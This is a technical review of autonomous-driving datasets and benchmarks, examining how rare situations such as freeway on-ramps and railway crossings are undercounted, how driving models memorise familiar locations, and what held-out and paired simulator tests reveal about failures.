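Human review removes material that isn't rare but can't recover what the filters missed, because reviewers look only at the 6,888 miles the filters selected and nobody searches the other 6.38 million. Some misses are likely to be systematic. A rule that depends on detected objects can't flag an object the detector failed to find, and those objects would be the most useful for studying coverage gaps.

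In the finished dataset, 1.7% of the segments show on-ramp behaviour. That is about 68 segments, or 23 minutes of video. Roughly half of these would be in the training set if on-ramp behaviour is equally common in each split.

It would be easy to read the 1.7% as the share of driving that takes place on ramps. But it is a share of the driving that survived the filters, and most uneventful ramps presumably did not. The two shares are related by Bayes' rule:

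$$P(\text{ramp}) = \frac{P(\text{ramp} \mid \text{selected})\; P(\text{selected})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{ramp})}.$$

About five in a million miles of driving are both on a ramp and unusual enough to keep (1.7% × 0.03%), if we treat shares of miles and shares of segments as interchangeable. Dividing that figure by the share of ramp driving that the filters and reviewers keep would give ramps' share of all miles, but nobody has published the share they keep, so the published figures fit a wide range of answers. Ramps make up 0.5% of all miles if 0.1% of ramp driving is kept, but only 0.05% if 1% is kept because merging at speed is often difficult.

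The 68 segments lean towards awkward ramps, which is good for testing, but a model trained only on them would learn from few ramps where a car simply speeds up and joins a gap.

To compare rarity between datasets, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rate how rare front-camera sequences looked, from 0 to 100. The top tenth of their own dataset averaged about 93, and the dataset scored higher than the others throughout. These scores are a language model's ratings, not counts of how often situations occur, though some dataset builders now use such ratings to choose what to include.

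### A language model as the first filter

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,000 clips of long-tail driving from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. The work comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the robotaxi company Motional, whose logs supplied the clips.

Huang and colleagues took logs that engineers had already narrowed down and cut them into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. They gave each clip to Gemini 3.1 Pro as front-camera images only, at one per second. Following the steps in the prompt, the model first describes the scene, then summarises what the car does, lists unusual elements and states whether each of them changed the car's behaviour. It then judges how dangerous and how rare the situation is, assigns one or more of 14 scenario types, and gives a score from 1 to 10.

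Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more, confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail scenarios and discarded the rest. They also marked the moment when the car had to decide, and the final 20-second clip is centred on that moment.

The experts disagreed with the model on almost one in five of the clips it selected. Those clips do little harm because the experts remove them. But rare clips that the model wrongly scores below 5 are lost, because no expert sees them. If 20,000 clips passed at the 81.72% confirmation rate, the experts saw about 24,500, which leaves at least 75,000 that only the model judged. If the model underrated 2% of those, the dataset would be missing 1,500 rare clips, and the confirmation rate would be the same. Experts could estimate this loss by checking a random thousand of the clips the model rejected.

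Some of the errors should result from the design. A front camera doesn't show a lorry coming up fast from behind, so when a car on a ramp brakes to let the lorry pass, the car appears to hesitate for no reason. The model also has to estimate how rare a scene is "in standard driving datasets", and its estimate can only be a guess. The experts start from the model's label, which may make them more likely to agree with it.

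For the railway crossing, the most important rule is that a clip counts only if something unusual changes how the car drives. Huang and colleagues assign a 3 or 4 on the scale to clips where an unusual object is present but doesn't affect the driving. The rule is reasonable, because without it the dataset would fill up with odd things on the pavement that no driver needs to react to. But it excludes clips of a car correctly driving over an open crossing, because the car doesn't change its behaviour. It may also exclude clips where the car wrongly ignored a hazard but no harm followed.

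The list of scenario types has the same slant. It includes "malfunctioning gates" as an example of a traffic-control anomaly and irregular merging as an unusual traffic pattern. A crossing with working gates or an ordinary freeway entry would count as normal driving.

Huang and colleagues warn that the scenario shares in their dataset do not describe "the natural frequency of events in routine driving". Normal driving made up 44.3% of the scenario types in the pool that the model screened, but none of those in the final dataset. Work zones make up so much of the final dataset that the developers ran a separate check with fewer of them in training.

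### Railway crossings in the class lists

If a dataset has no label for a crossing or its gates, nobody can count them without going back to the images.

Caesar and colleagues reduced the 23 annotated classes of nuScenes to ten for detection by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Weights & Biases' *The nuScenes Dataset* lists the ten: barrier, bicycle, bus, car, construction vehicle, motorcycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, trailer and truck. None is a railway crossing or a gate. The closest is "barrier", which appears in the full list under movable objects, next to debris.

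The cut-off works against rare objects. The counts in *data card nuScenes* imply about 1.17 million boxes in all, so a class needs almost 1% of them to be kept as a separate class. Barriers have 152,087 boxes, but debris has 3,016 and animals 787. Even if the annotators had boxed every railway gate that the cars passed in Boston and Singapore, gates would probably have missed the cut-off too, as animals did.

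Leaving out fixed structures makes some sense for a robotaxi with a map, but the state of the gates would still need a label.

Cityscapes is an older dataset of street scenes from 50 cities. Its annotations assign a class to each pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). *RailSem19*, the paper behind a railway dataset, identifies two of the 35 Cityscapes classes as relevant to railways, "rail track" and "train".

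Most models that train on Cityscapes never learn the "rail track" class, although the images contain rails. Debian's *cityscapes.py*, a copy of a label table that training software uses, gives the class the number 255, which means "ignore", and also excludes it from scoring. A network therefore incurs no penalty for labeling rails as "road".

The newer long-tail datasets don't fill the gap. WOD-E2E contains only camera images, the car's path, a route command, a category and some human ratings of possible paths, with no object or map labels. nuReasoning has boxes, maps and traffic-light states, but its scenario list includes gates only when they are broken.

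### Pictures of crossings from other viewpoints

Images of railway crossings do exist in quantity, but hardly any come from an approaching car.

In *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) compare eleven public railway datasets with their own. Nearly all show the view from a train. ESRORAD is the only one they discuss that was recorded from a car, and it has few railway scenes. Their benchmark labels rails and seven kinds of object: trains, signals that face the train, signal poles, the poles that carry overhead wires, road vehicles, bicycles and people.

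RailSem19 is arguably the most useful rail dataset for cars. It contains 8,500 images taken from trains and trams, many of them showing railway crossings or trams on city streets, according to WildDash, the site that hosts it. WildDash also recommends the dataset for road applications, which is fair only as far as appearance is concerned. The pixel labels are largely compatible with Cityscapes, so developers could use them to teach a network what rails look like.

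Images from a train driver's cab couldn't be used to teach a driving model how to approach a level crossing. The rails run away from the camera towards the horizon, while from a car they lie across the road. The warning lights and signs face the road, so the cab camera records them from the side or from behind. The gates are normally down by the time a train gets close, so open gates should be even rarer in these images than in recordings from cars. A train driver neither steers nor checks for room beyond the crossing, so there is no path for a driving model to imitate.

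Fixed cameras have a different limitation. For *Intelligent Railroad Grade Crossing*, Amin, Chimba and colleagues (2024) filmed crossings around Nashville from the roadside to detect vehicles, people and trains. Their detector reached 96% precision, but its camera doesn't move and is already installed at the crossing, so the detector doesn't have to find it.

The most promising collection comes from California. Goulart, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Rail Crossing Safety Analysis*, gathered 3,285 street-level images of 289 crossings from Mapillary, a site where volunteers upload pictures. They kept only panoramas and turned the view towards the crossing. They also wanted official accident reports for each crossing, so for most of the study they used a smaller set of 1,634 images from 149 crossings, all with at least one reported accident.

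Here the viewpoint is roughly right, and the images are in the order a driver would see them. But Goulart and colleagues wanted to rate the safety of crossings, so they trained a model to predict the number of accidents per year. That target doesn't include the state of the gates or what the driver did. A crossing has the same label whether its gates are up or down, so a model could learn the task perfectly and still ignore the difference.

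The sequences also start too late for driving, because a car has to recognise the crossing well before the point where the first image was taken. Goulart and colleagues aimed for images within 20 metres of the crossing. At 50 km/h a car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, and stopping from that speed with gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 32 metres even if the driver reacts at once.

| Source | Viewpoint | Nearest thing to a crossing label | State of the gates |
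|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, detection task | Car | "Barrier" | No |
| Cityscapes | Car | "Rail track", usually ignored in training | No |
| WOD-E2E | Car | A search criterion for rails at intersections | No |
| nuReasoning | Car | "Malfunctioning gates" in a scenario type | Only as a fault |
| RAIL-BENCH | Train | Rails, trains, railway signals | No |
| Amin and colleagues | Fixed camera | Trains | No |
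| Goulart and colleagues | Street-level panorama | An accident score for the whole crossing | No |

A dataset would fill the gap if it included recordings of the approach with the gates up in some runs and down in others, labels for the gates' state, and the path the driver took. None of these datasets includes all three.

### Private data, and rare things that models still recognise

All these counts describe public data. Many academic models learn from nothing else, so the counts are a good guide to those models, but they are a poor guide to the cars on the road. The logs in Waymo's case study alone cover 6.4 million miles. If ramps were 0.5% of that, the higher of the two values above, the company would have over 30,000 miles of ramp driving, compared with the 23 minutes it released. Tesla and other carmakers collect recordings from their customers' cars and don't publish what is in them,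 so outsiders can't tell whether these companies lack examples of open crossings or have many.

Rarity also doesn't determine whether a model fails. In a small trial, Goulart and colleagues showed a sequence from one crossing to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model that they had not trained on crossings. It reported the gate arm and the X-shaped crossing sign in all ten runs, and a "do not stop on tracks" sign in eight. According to the paper's table, it never reported the flashing lights mounted above the road. One crossing is very little evidence, and detecting a gate arm is easier than judging whether it is up. Still, the model must have learned about gates from something other than a driving dataset's class list.

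## Experiments that hold out places and road types

A hold-out test can measure how much a gap in the training data affects a model, which counting the gaps doesn't show. Developers train two models, one on all the data and one without a given place or road type, and compare them on scenes from that place or road type.

Both models have to drive the same scenes, because some scenes are harder than others. Let $S_{\text{full}}(x)$ be the score on scene $x$ of the model with full training, and $S_{\text{held}}(x)$ the score of the other model. Over a set $X$ of test scenes, the gap between them is

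$$G(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big(S_{\text{full}}(x) - S_{\text{held}}(x)\big).$$

The scenes in $X$ must be left out of both models' training data, or the gap would partly measure how well the first model has memorised individual recordings. The gap can also have causes other than the removed part. For example, removing a city changes the mix of speeds and junctions in the training data. Testers can check for this by computing the gap on scenes unrelated to the removed part, where it should be close to zero. They can also include a model that gets no sensor input and so can't recognise places.

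Most hold-out tests remove places from the training data. Recordings usually include the car's position, so removing a neighbourhood is easy, but removing all freeway entries requires someone to find them first.

### Memorised maps

Researchers first noticed the problem of repeated places in online mapping, where a network draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from its sensor data. The official nuScenes split puts different recordings in the training and validation sets, but recordings in both sets can show the same streets. This is fair for testing car detection, because the cars change between recordings, but the road features that a mapping network has to draw stay the same. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *StreamMapNet* that a model could memorise which map belongs to which location, do very well on the validation scenes and fail completely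 anywhere new.

Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that about 80% of the nuScenes validation samples and 85% of the test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, which comes from six US cities, the shares are 45% and 42%. They redrew both datasets' splits so that the training and test areas no longer overlapped, and retrained existing models. The best camera model on nuScenes, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 in mean average precision, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres for a line's position. On Argoverse 2 it fell only from 65.3 to 55.2. A greater variety of streets may explain the smaller drop, since Argoverse 2 covers about 17 square kilometres and nuScenes about 5.

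These pairs of scores come from different test scenes, so harder streets could account for some of the fall. Another experiment by Lilja and colleagues suggests that memorisation is the main cause. nuScenes has object labels for only two frames a second, but map labels depend only on the car's position, so they could also train MapTRv2 on the frames in between. The model saw four times as many images of the same drives, over a similar number of training steps. Accuracy rose by up to 24.9 points on the official split but by at most 0.7 on the new one. The extra images helped the model memorise familiar streets but taught it almost nothing about others. Developers who want a model to handle unfamiliar freeway ramps should therefore probably record more ramps rather than more frames of the same ones.

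Some mapping papers now report results on both kinds of split. The model in *MapLightning* (2026) beats MapTracker by 1.6 points on the original nuScenes split and by 5.5 points on the one Yuan and colleagues used, so the choice of split also affects the measured gap between methods.

### The geographic split of NAVSIM

Mapping benchmarks score the map itself, whereas NAVSIM scores only the planned path, so having memorized a street might not help a model much with planning.

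Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the standard NAVSIM test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Discarding those scenes would have left too few for testing, so they divided the four cities (Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore) into regions and assigned each region entirely to training, validation or testing. This reduced the overlap to 0.2%.

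They trained each model once on the original split and once on the geographic split, with about 84,000 to 85,000 scenes each time, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. For many of these scenes, only the original split's training data included the same street, recorded on a different drive.

DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar. Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR, a recent leader on NAVSIM, use only cameras. Ego-MLP uses no sensors and plans from the car's own motion. The table gives PDM scores and how many points each model loses when it trains on the geographic split.

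| Model | Original split | Geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise streets, so its loss of 1.5 points probably comes from the different mix of training scenes. The models with sensors lose more.

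The last two columns are the best evidence that memory is responsible. They separate the 6,769 scenes where a car in the original training data had passed within 5 metres in the same direction from the 1,172 where none had. The loss is almost entirely at the places the original-split models had seen before. If the geographic split simply produced worse models, they should do worse in both groups.

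LTF's negative value means its geographic-split version did better at unvisited places. Poh and colleagues traced this to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, and without those drives the difference shrinks to −0.2. The effect of memory also appears within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh separately, except that DrivoR's in Boston is too small to distinguish from zero. The separate results matter because Singapore supplies 739 of the 1,172 unvisited scenes, so a difference between cities could look like an effect of memory when the cities are combined. DrivoR's results are also the least certain because it had only one training run per split, while DiffusionDrive and LTF had three.

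Most of the loss comes from scenes that score zero. A plan that leaves the road gets a PDM score of zero, however good it is otherwise. The share of zero scores rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive, while its other scenes lost 1.4 points on average. In one Pittsburgh scene, on a narrow road with a slight bend, the geographic-split models planned a path a few decimetres further left, and their score fell from 98 to 0. About half of DrivoR's loss comes from road exits of less than half a metre, so its 3.4-point loss may overstate the danger. DiffusionDrive's largest losses come from exits of half a metre or more.

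DiffusionDrive and LTF also map their surroundings, and these maps show more directly what the models have memorised. About 65% of the mapped area is out of sight, either outside the camera images or hidden behind something. Poh and colleagues scored each map by its overlap with the real road, where 1 is a perfect match. After training on the original split, DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 on the hidden road and 0.66 on the visible road. The model uses only the current moment's sensor data, so it must have learned the hidden part in training. After training on the geographic split, it scored 0.48 on the hidden road and 0.54 on the visible road.

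Training models to draw maps does not seem to be the only reason they memorise streets. When Poh and colleagues removed the map task, DiffusionDrive's loss stayed at about 5.5 points and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8, though they trained each version only once. DrivoR never had a map task.

A good score on a familiar street doesn't show that the model perceives the railway crossing there, because the model may have learned how cars drive at that spot. A freeway ramp has the same problem, since its curve and the length of its merging lane are the same on every visit.

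Poh and colleagues deliberately gave every set a share of intersections, highways, roundabouts and drop-off zones, so their models drove in new places of familiar types. The study doesn't show what happens when a whole road type is missing from training, which could hurt performance more.

They also tested SparseDrive, another end-to-end model, on nuScenes with the split from Lilja and colleagues. Its map accuracy fell from 55.1% to 22.3%, and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Its object detection score also fell from 41.8% to 32.8%, even though cars and pedestrians don't stay in one place. Here each version was tested on different scenes, so we can't tell how much of the change came from harder scenes.

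### The dispute over Pittsburgh

By contrast, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance. They removed Pittsburgh from the model's training data and tested it on Pittsburgh scenes from a harder version of NAVSIM. This version tests each model first on the recorded images, then on artificial images from positions the car might have reached a few seconds later. The combined score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They also removed two simulated towns from training in CARLA, and the closed-loop score there barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2.

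Poh and colleagues also trained DiffusionDrive and LTF without Pittsburgh, but tested them only on recorded scenes. On the standard benchmark, DiffusionDrive lost 10.8 points in Pittsburgh and LTF lost 10.6, while both lost less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded stage of the harder benchmark, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points and LTF lost 15.9.

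The experiments used different models and different scenes, so their results don't directly contradict each other. I think the scenes more likely explain the difference, because DrivoR lost points on recorded scenes in the geographic-split study, including 9.1 points at Pittsburgh locations where a training car had passed. In the artificial images, the car starts away from the recorded path, so remembering the path earlier cars took may help less. The images may also look different enough from camera images to make a street harder to recognise.

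Chance may also explain part of the difference. Poh and colleagues measured DiffusionDrive's loss of 19.4 points on 174 Pittsburgh scenes, and they give a 95% interval of 12.0 to 28.9 points. Löwens and colleagues used a similar number of recorded scenes plus the artificial ones, so their rise of 3.7 points could easily be noise. The two groups also seem to have removed different amounts of data. Löwens and colleagues report that about 80% of the training set remained, while the counts from Poh and colleagues imply that 91% did.

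The easiest first step would be to split the combined score from Löwens and colleagues into its two stages, which needs no new training. If DrivoR trained without Pittsburgh did worse on the recorded images but not on the artificial ones, the type of scene would explain the disagreement. If it did equally well on both, the next step would be to train DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh and test it on the standard recorded scenes. LTF should also be tested on the artificial scenes. DiffusionDrive can't be, because those scenes have no lidar data.

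Leaving two towns out of training may have had little visible effect in CARLA because simulated towns probably share many buildings and textures, which would make a new town more familiar than a new city. DrivoR also completed only about a quarter of the CARLA routes successfully, with or without those towns in training, so other weaknesses may have hidden an effect.

So far, the evidence that models benefit from memorizing places is strong for recorded scenes and unsettled for artificial ones. A car in a new city gets real camera images, as in the recorded tests, but it also drifts from the path a human would have taken, as in the artificial ones.

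### High scores without seeing the traffic

The main experiment in *Driving on Memory* raises a different problem with NAVSIM, which is that a model can score well without seeing the current scene. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features describe the road, but not the cars or traffic lights at the moment of the test. This version scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with camera images and 72.9 with neither images nor stored features.

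A model that can't see the traffic should do much worse than that. Löwens and colleagues explain that the model still gets the car's initial speed and acceleration, which show whether the human driver had already begun to brake. This resembles the shortcut ChauffeurNet learned at stop signs. The planned path also lasts only four seconds, so a model that drives slowly avoids most collisions and loses only some points for progress.

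In 135 scenes with a merging vehicle, the version without live images scored 92.2, slightly higher than the version with cameras (91.5). A hold-out test of freeway entry on NAVSIM might therefore show no drop in score even if the model failed to perceive the freeway traffic.

Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, is more demanding. Its routes are longer, and they all start from a standstill, so the model can't infer anything from its initial speed. The version with cameras scored 61.0, and the version without live images scored 34.7. The version without them still completed all five routes in which another car joins from an on-ramp ahead, because it slowed down before the merge every time. Slowing down did no harm because there was little other traffic, but it might on a busy freeway.

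### Road types missing from a planner's training

A few studies come closer to testing a manoeuvre that is missing from the training data. In two of them, the planners receive object-level data (the true position, size and speed of every road user) plus a map. Perception errors can't occur, so failures come from planning or from information that the data format leaves out.

Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner only on urban streets, intersections and roundabouts in a simulated version of Parma, Italy. Its input is an overhead drawing of the scene that extends 96 metres in each direction, with other vehicles shaded by speed. Flow matching trains the network to turn an initial guess into a finished plan in a few small steps. The plan is a sequence of accelerations and steering curvatures.

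The researchers then tested the planner at ten locations missing from its training, including highway segments and unfamiliar urban areas. The planner's average speed in training was 23 km/h, and speeds in the new scenes went up to 90 km/h. Even so, it collided in 2.75% of the runs at new locations and 3.75% at familiar ones, and completed about 98% of the route in both. Ceresini and colleagues explain that highways have fewer tight turns and difficult interactions. Their videos also show that the car had more trouble staying in the middle of its lane at highway speed.

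This is encouraging, but it isn't a test of freeway entry. Some of the simulator's highway segments have ramps, but the paper combines highway and urban scenes in one score. The 2.75% collision rate is also puzzling, because it would mean 2.75 collisions in the stated 100 runs.

The drawing's range would also be a limit in a merge. By the earlier formula, a car joining 90 km/h traffic needs information about vehicles 56 metres behind it if it leaves the ramp at 72 km/h, and 106 metres if it leaves at 36 km/h. The drawing covers only the first case. Ceresini and colleagues report that one of the main causes of collisions was cars that appeared close behind at a much higher speed and didn't brake hard enough.

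*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests whether a system trained by reinforcement learning only at intersections can merge onto a freeway from an on-ramp without further training. When the learned system controlled the car directly, it failed to transfer at all, which the paper attributes to control commands that didn't suit the new road layout. Two other systems included a model-predictive controller, which repeatedly calculates the best path for the next few seconds from a model of how the car moves. They succeeded in 83.3% to 87.8% of merges in the hardest traffic. The controller probably accounts for much of this success, because it doesn't have to learn the shape of a ramp from examples.

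*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing nuPlan planners in new cities. nuPlan is a dataset of driving in US cities and Singapore, and the 1,182 test scenes came from four German cities and San Francisco. The scenes were taken from drone recordings, which include road users that a parked van could hide from a car's sensors. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100 and come from closed-loop tests in which the other traffic repeats its recorded movements.

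| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, with rules added | 92.9 | 36.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 |
| Recorded human driving | – | 96.4 | 90.7 |

The five planners' scores are within 10 points of each other on familiar data but spread across almost 39 points in the new cities. A developer comparing CaRL and PLUTO on familiar scenes would have seen a difference of one point.

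Missing training data doesn't explain the whole drop. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules rather than learning to drive from recordings, yet it lost almost 45 points. The new scenes are harder, with many more pedestrians and cyclists. The three imitation planners lost 50 to 56 points, only about 5 to 11 more than PDM-Closed. However, PDM-Closed won a nuPlan competition, and its developers may have tuned its rules to the familiar scenes.

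The results also depend on the scoring limits and on how the other vehicles behave. Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several limits because the human recordings would otherwise have scored only 65 in the new cities. For example, they let a car leave the drivable area by up to 3 metres instead of 0.3. The planners would probably have scored worse under the original limits. But when the other vehicles reacted to the planner's car instead of repeating their recorded movements, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0.

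### Perception's share of the loss

Canevaro and colleagues show that a planner can do badly in a new city even with perfect information about every road user, so perception may not be the cause when a camera-based model scores badly there. Ceresini and colleagues, however, provide some evidence that planning can carry over to highways when the input is accurate. If a camera-based model with a similar planner failed on the same highways, perception would be the most likely cause.

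To measure perception's share, testers could run the same planner twice on the held-out road type, once with its own perception and once with true object data. If $L$ is the number of points a planner loses because a road type was missing from its training, then

$$L_{\text{perception}} \approx L_{\text{sensors}} - L_{\text{true objects}}.$$

If leaving freeway entry out of training lowers the score by 15 points with cameras but by 5 points with true object data, perception accounts for roughly 10 points of the drop. This is an approximation, because a planner might cope with small perception errors on an ordinary street but not in a merge. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

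There seems to be no published study that removes only freeway entry from the training data of a sensor-based model. I also know of none that removes only railway crossings, though one may exist. So there seems to be no direct measurement of how much either gap worsens the performance of a car that perceives the road with cameras or lidar.

Such a study is hard to do with public data. For ramps, a map could identify the recordings to remove, but few would be left for testing. Even with 182 unvisited scenes in Boston, the 95% interval for LTF's loss in the geographic-split study ran from −6.9 to 2.5 points. WOD-E2E has only about 68 segments with ramps, so a loss of several points could go unnoticed. For railway crossings, testers would also need to label the state of the gates. Moving a model from one city to another, such as from Boston to Singapore, avoids this work but changes the roads,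 the traffic and the side of the road people drive on all at once, while a paired test in a simulator can change only the gates.

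## Simulator experiments that change one thing in a scene

In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained a driving agent in two CARLA towns and tested it in two others, with the same weather everywhere and no other traffic. The agent completed its route in 85.6% of runs in one new town and 36.6% in the other. Even with these controls, the results can't show whether the junctions, the curves or the lane layout caused the lower completion rate.

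In a paired test of one feature, let $\bar S_A(1)$ be a model's average score at a set of places $A$ with the feature present, and $\bar S_A(0)$ its average at the same places without it. If testers instead compare scenes from two different sets of places, $A$ and $B$, they get

$$\bar S_A(1) - \bar S_B(0) = \underbrace{\bar S_A(1) - \bar S_A(0)}_{\text{effect of the feature}} + \underbrace{\bar S_A(0) - \bar S_B(0)}_{\text{effect of the places}}.$$

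Suppose a model handles 90% of railway crossings with lowered gates, all of them in cities, and 70% of crossings with raised gates, all of them in the country. The 20-point difference might come entirely from the country roads. If testers run every crossing with the gates lowered and again with them raised, both groups contain the same places, so location can't account for any difference in the results.

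The two runs still diverge once the model acts differently, because other cars react to it. The difference between the runs therefore includes all the later effects of the change, and it doesn't show whether perception or planning failed.

### One hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 such pairs in CARLA. The routes average 219 metres and lie in Town 13, a map of about 100 square kilometres with housing, industry and countryside. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario or no special event. The other has the same road and traffic plus one of 17 new kinds of scenario, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios.

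Each run gets a driving score (DS), which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The success rate (SR) is the share of runs with a perfect driving score. The benchmark combines them in a harmonic mean,

$$\text{HM} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{DS} \cdot \text{SR}}{\text{DS} + \text{SR}},$$

which is zero if a model never succeeds, however far it gets.

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models and one rule-based planner, and averaged three evaluations of each learned model. The table gives success rates.

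| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object data | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
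| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True object data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The learned models lose 22.8% of their success rate on average, or 15 percentage points. Among them, PlanT 2.0 does best on the familiar routes but falls behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones.

Relative changes can make a weak model look better than it is. Orion lost only 11.5%, but it was already failing on almost half of the familiar routes. UniAD's combined score rose by 84% in one category, but only from about 7 to 13.

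The rule-based planner lost only 1.7% of its combined score, but it had perfect information about the scene, and the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its result shows that a car can drive the changed routes, but it isn't evidence that hand-written rules handle unexpected situations better than learned models do.

Newer models do better. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BridgeDrive succeeds on 85.0% of Fail2Drive routes, averaged over the familiar and changed versions. Even if it completed every familiar route, it must have succeeded on at least 70% of the changed ones, compared with 61.1% for TransFuser++. Adding the paper's own system of driving skills raises the average to 96.5%, but the developers had revised those skills partly on Fail2Drive. A version from before that revision raised SimLingo from 67.2% to 80.0%.

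### Which changes do the most damage

Gerstenecker and colleagues focused their breakdown by category on the four models that did well on the familiar routes. The table shows the relative change in these models' combined scores.

| What the changed route requires | Examples | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Waiting at a blocked road, staying behind pedestrians | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
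| Steering around something | Unknown obstacles, oddly parked cars, altered roadworks | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping | An animal in place of a pedestrian, a partly covered stop sign | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| No reaction | Roadworks outside the car's lane, a crowd on the pavement | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

The small loss for slowing and stopping is encouraging for perception, since a model that brakes for pedestrians often brakes for a deer or a zebra too. However, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD frequently missed or misclassified compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to place its pedestrian box around an animal's legs.

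The 53.6% fall in the blocked-road scenario is harder to interpret. In the animal scenario, the car has to brake in both halves of the pair, so the difference comes from the animal's appearance and shape. In the blocked-road scenario, the familiar half is an empty road, so the fall reflects both the unfamiliar obstacle and the need to react at all. Comparing the blocked road with a familiar reason to stop, such as a red light, would separate the two. The rule-based planner's score suggests that waiting isn't difficult in itself, but the 53.6% still shouldn't be attributed to missing training data alone.

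A lower score can also have a fairly harmless cause. When the researchers partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs. The model still identified the signs but stopped further back from the line, which CARLA penalised.

### Three failures, and where each began

In the **blocked road** scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. In one illustrated run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and the car hit it. This was a planning failure, since perception had worked. PlanT 2.0's result also suggests a planning problem. It receives exact object positions from the simulator, yet its combined score fell by 69.5%, the most of any model. A car could drive around every obstacle in the training data, so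 the models had no example of waiting at one. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't say how many of the TransFuser++ collisions followed a correct detection.

**The printed wall.** A large wall stands across the road, and in four out of five cases it has a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a car in it, which is a perception failure. TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it, but it didn't react either.

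Fixing perception probably wouldn't have been enough, though. The models' combined score of zero means they also failed at the remaining wall, which shows plain bricks. In another run, SimLingo reacted to a wall but tried to change lanes and crashed. PlanT 2.0 has no camera, so a photograph can't have misled it. Its failure must come from planning or from how its object list represents a wall.

Gerstenecker and colleagues parked CARLA's ordinary cars at unusual angles. The driving models TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often output the angle at which cars stand in CARLA's standard scenario, whatever the real angle was. Despite this perception error, both models still got past the car in the illustrated runs. The researchers suggest that the error even helped, presumably because it led to a manoeuvre the models had learned in training. A success score alone would not reveal such an error, so testers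 should record the detections as well as the outcome.

### What models learn from roadworks

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) had already found in *PlanT 2.0* that a planner can learn to rely on a narrow cue. PlanT 2.0 plans from a list of objects, so the researchers could move or delete a cone without editing a camera image and a matching lidar scan. As with the other planners that receive true object data, its mistakes can't come from perception.

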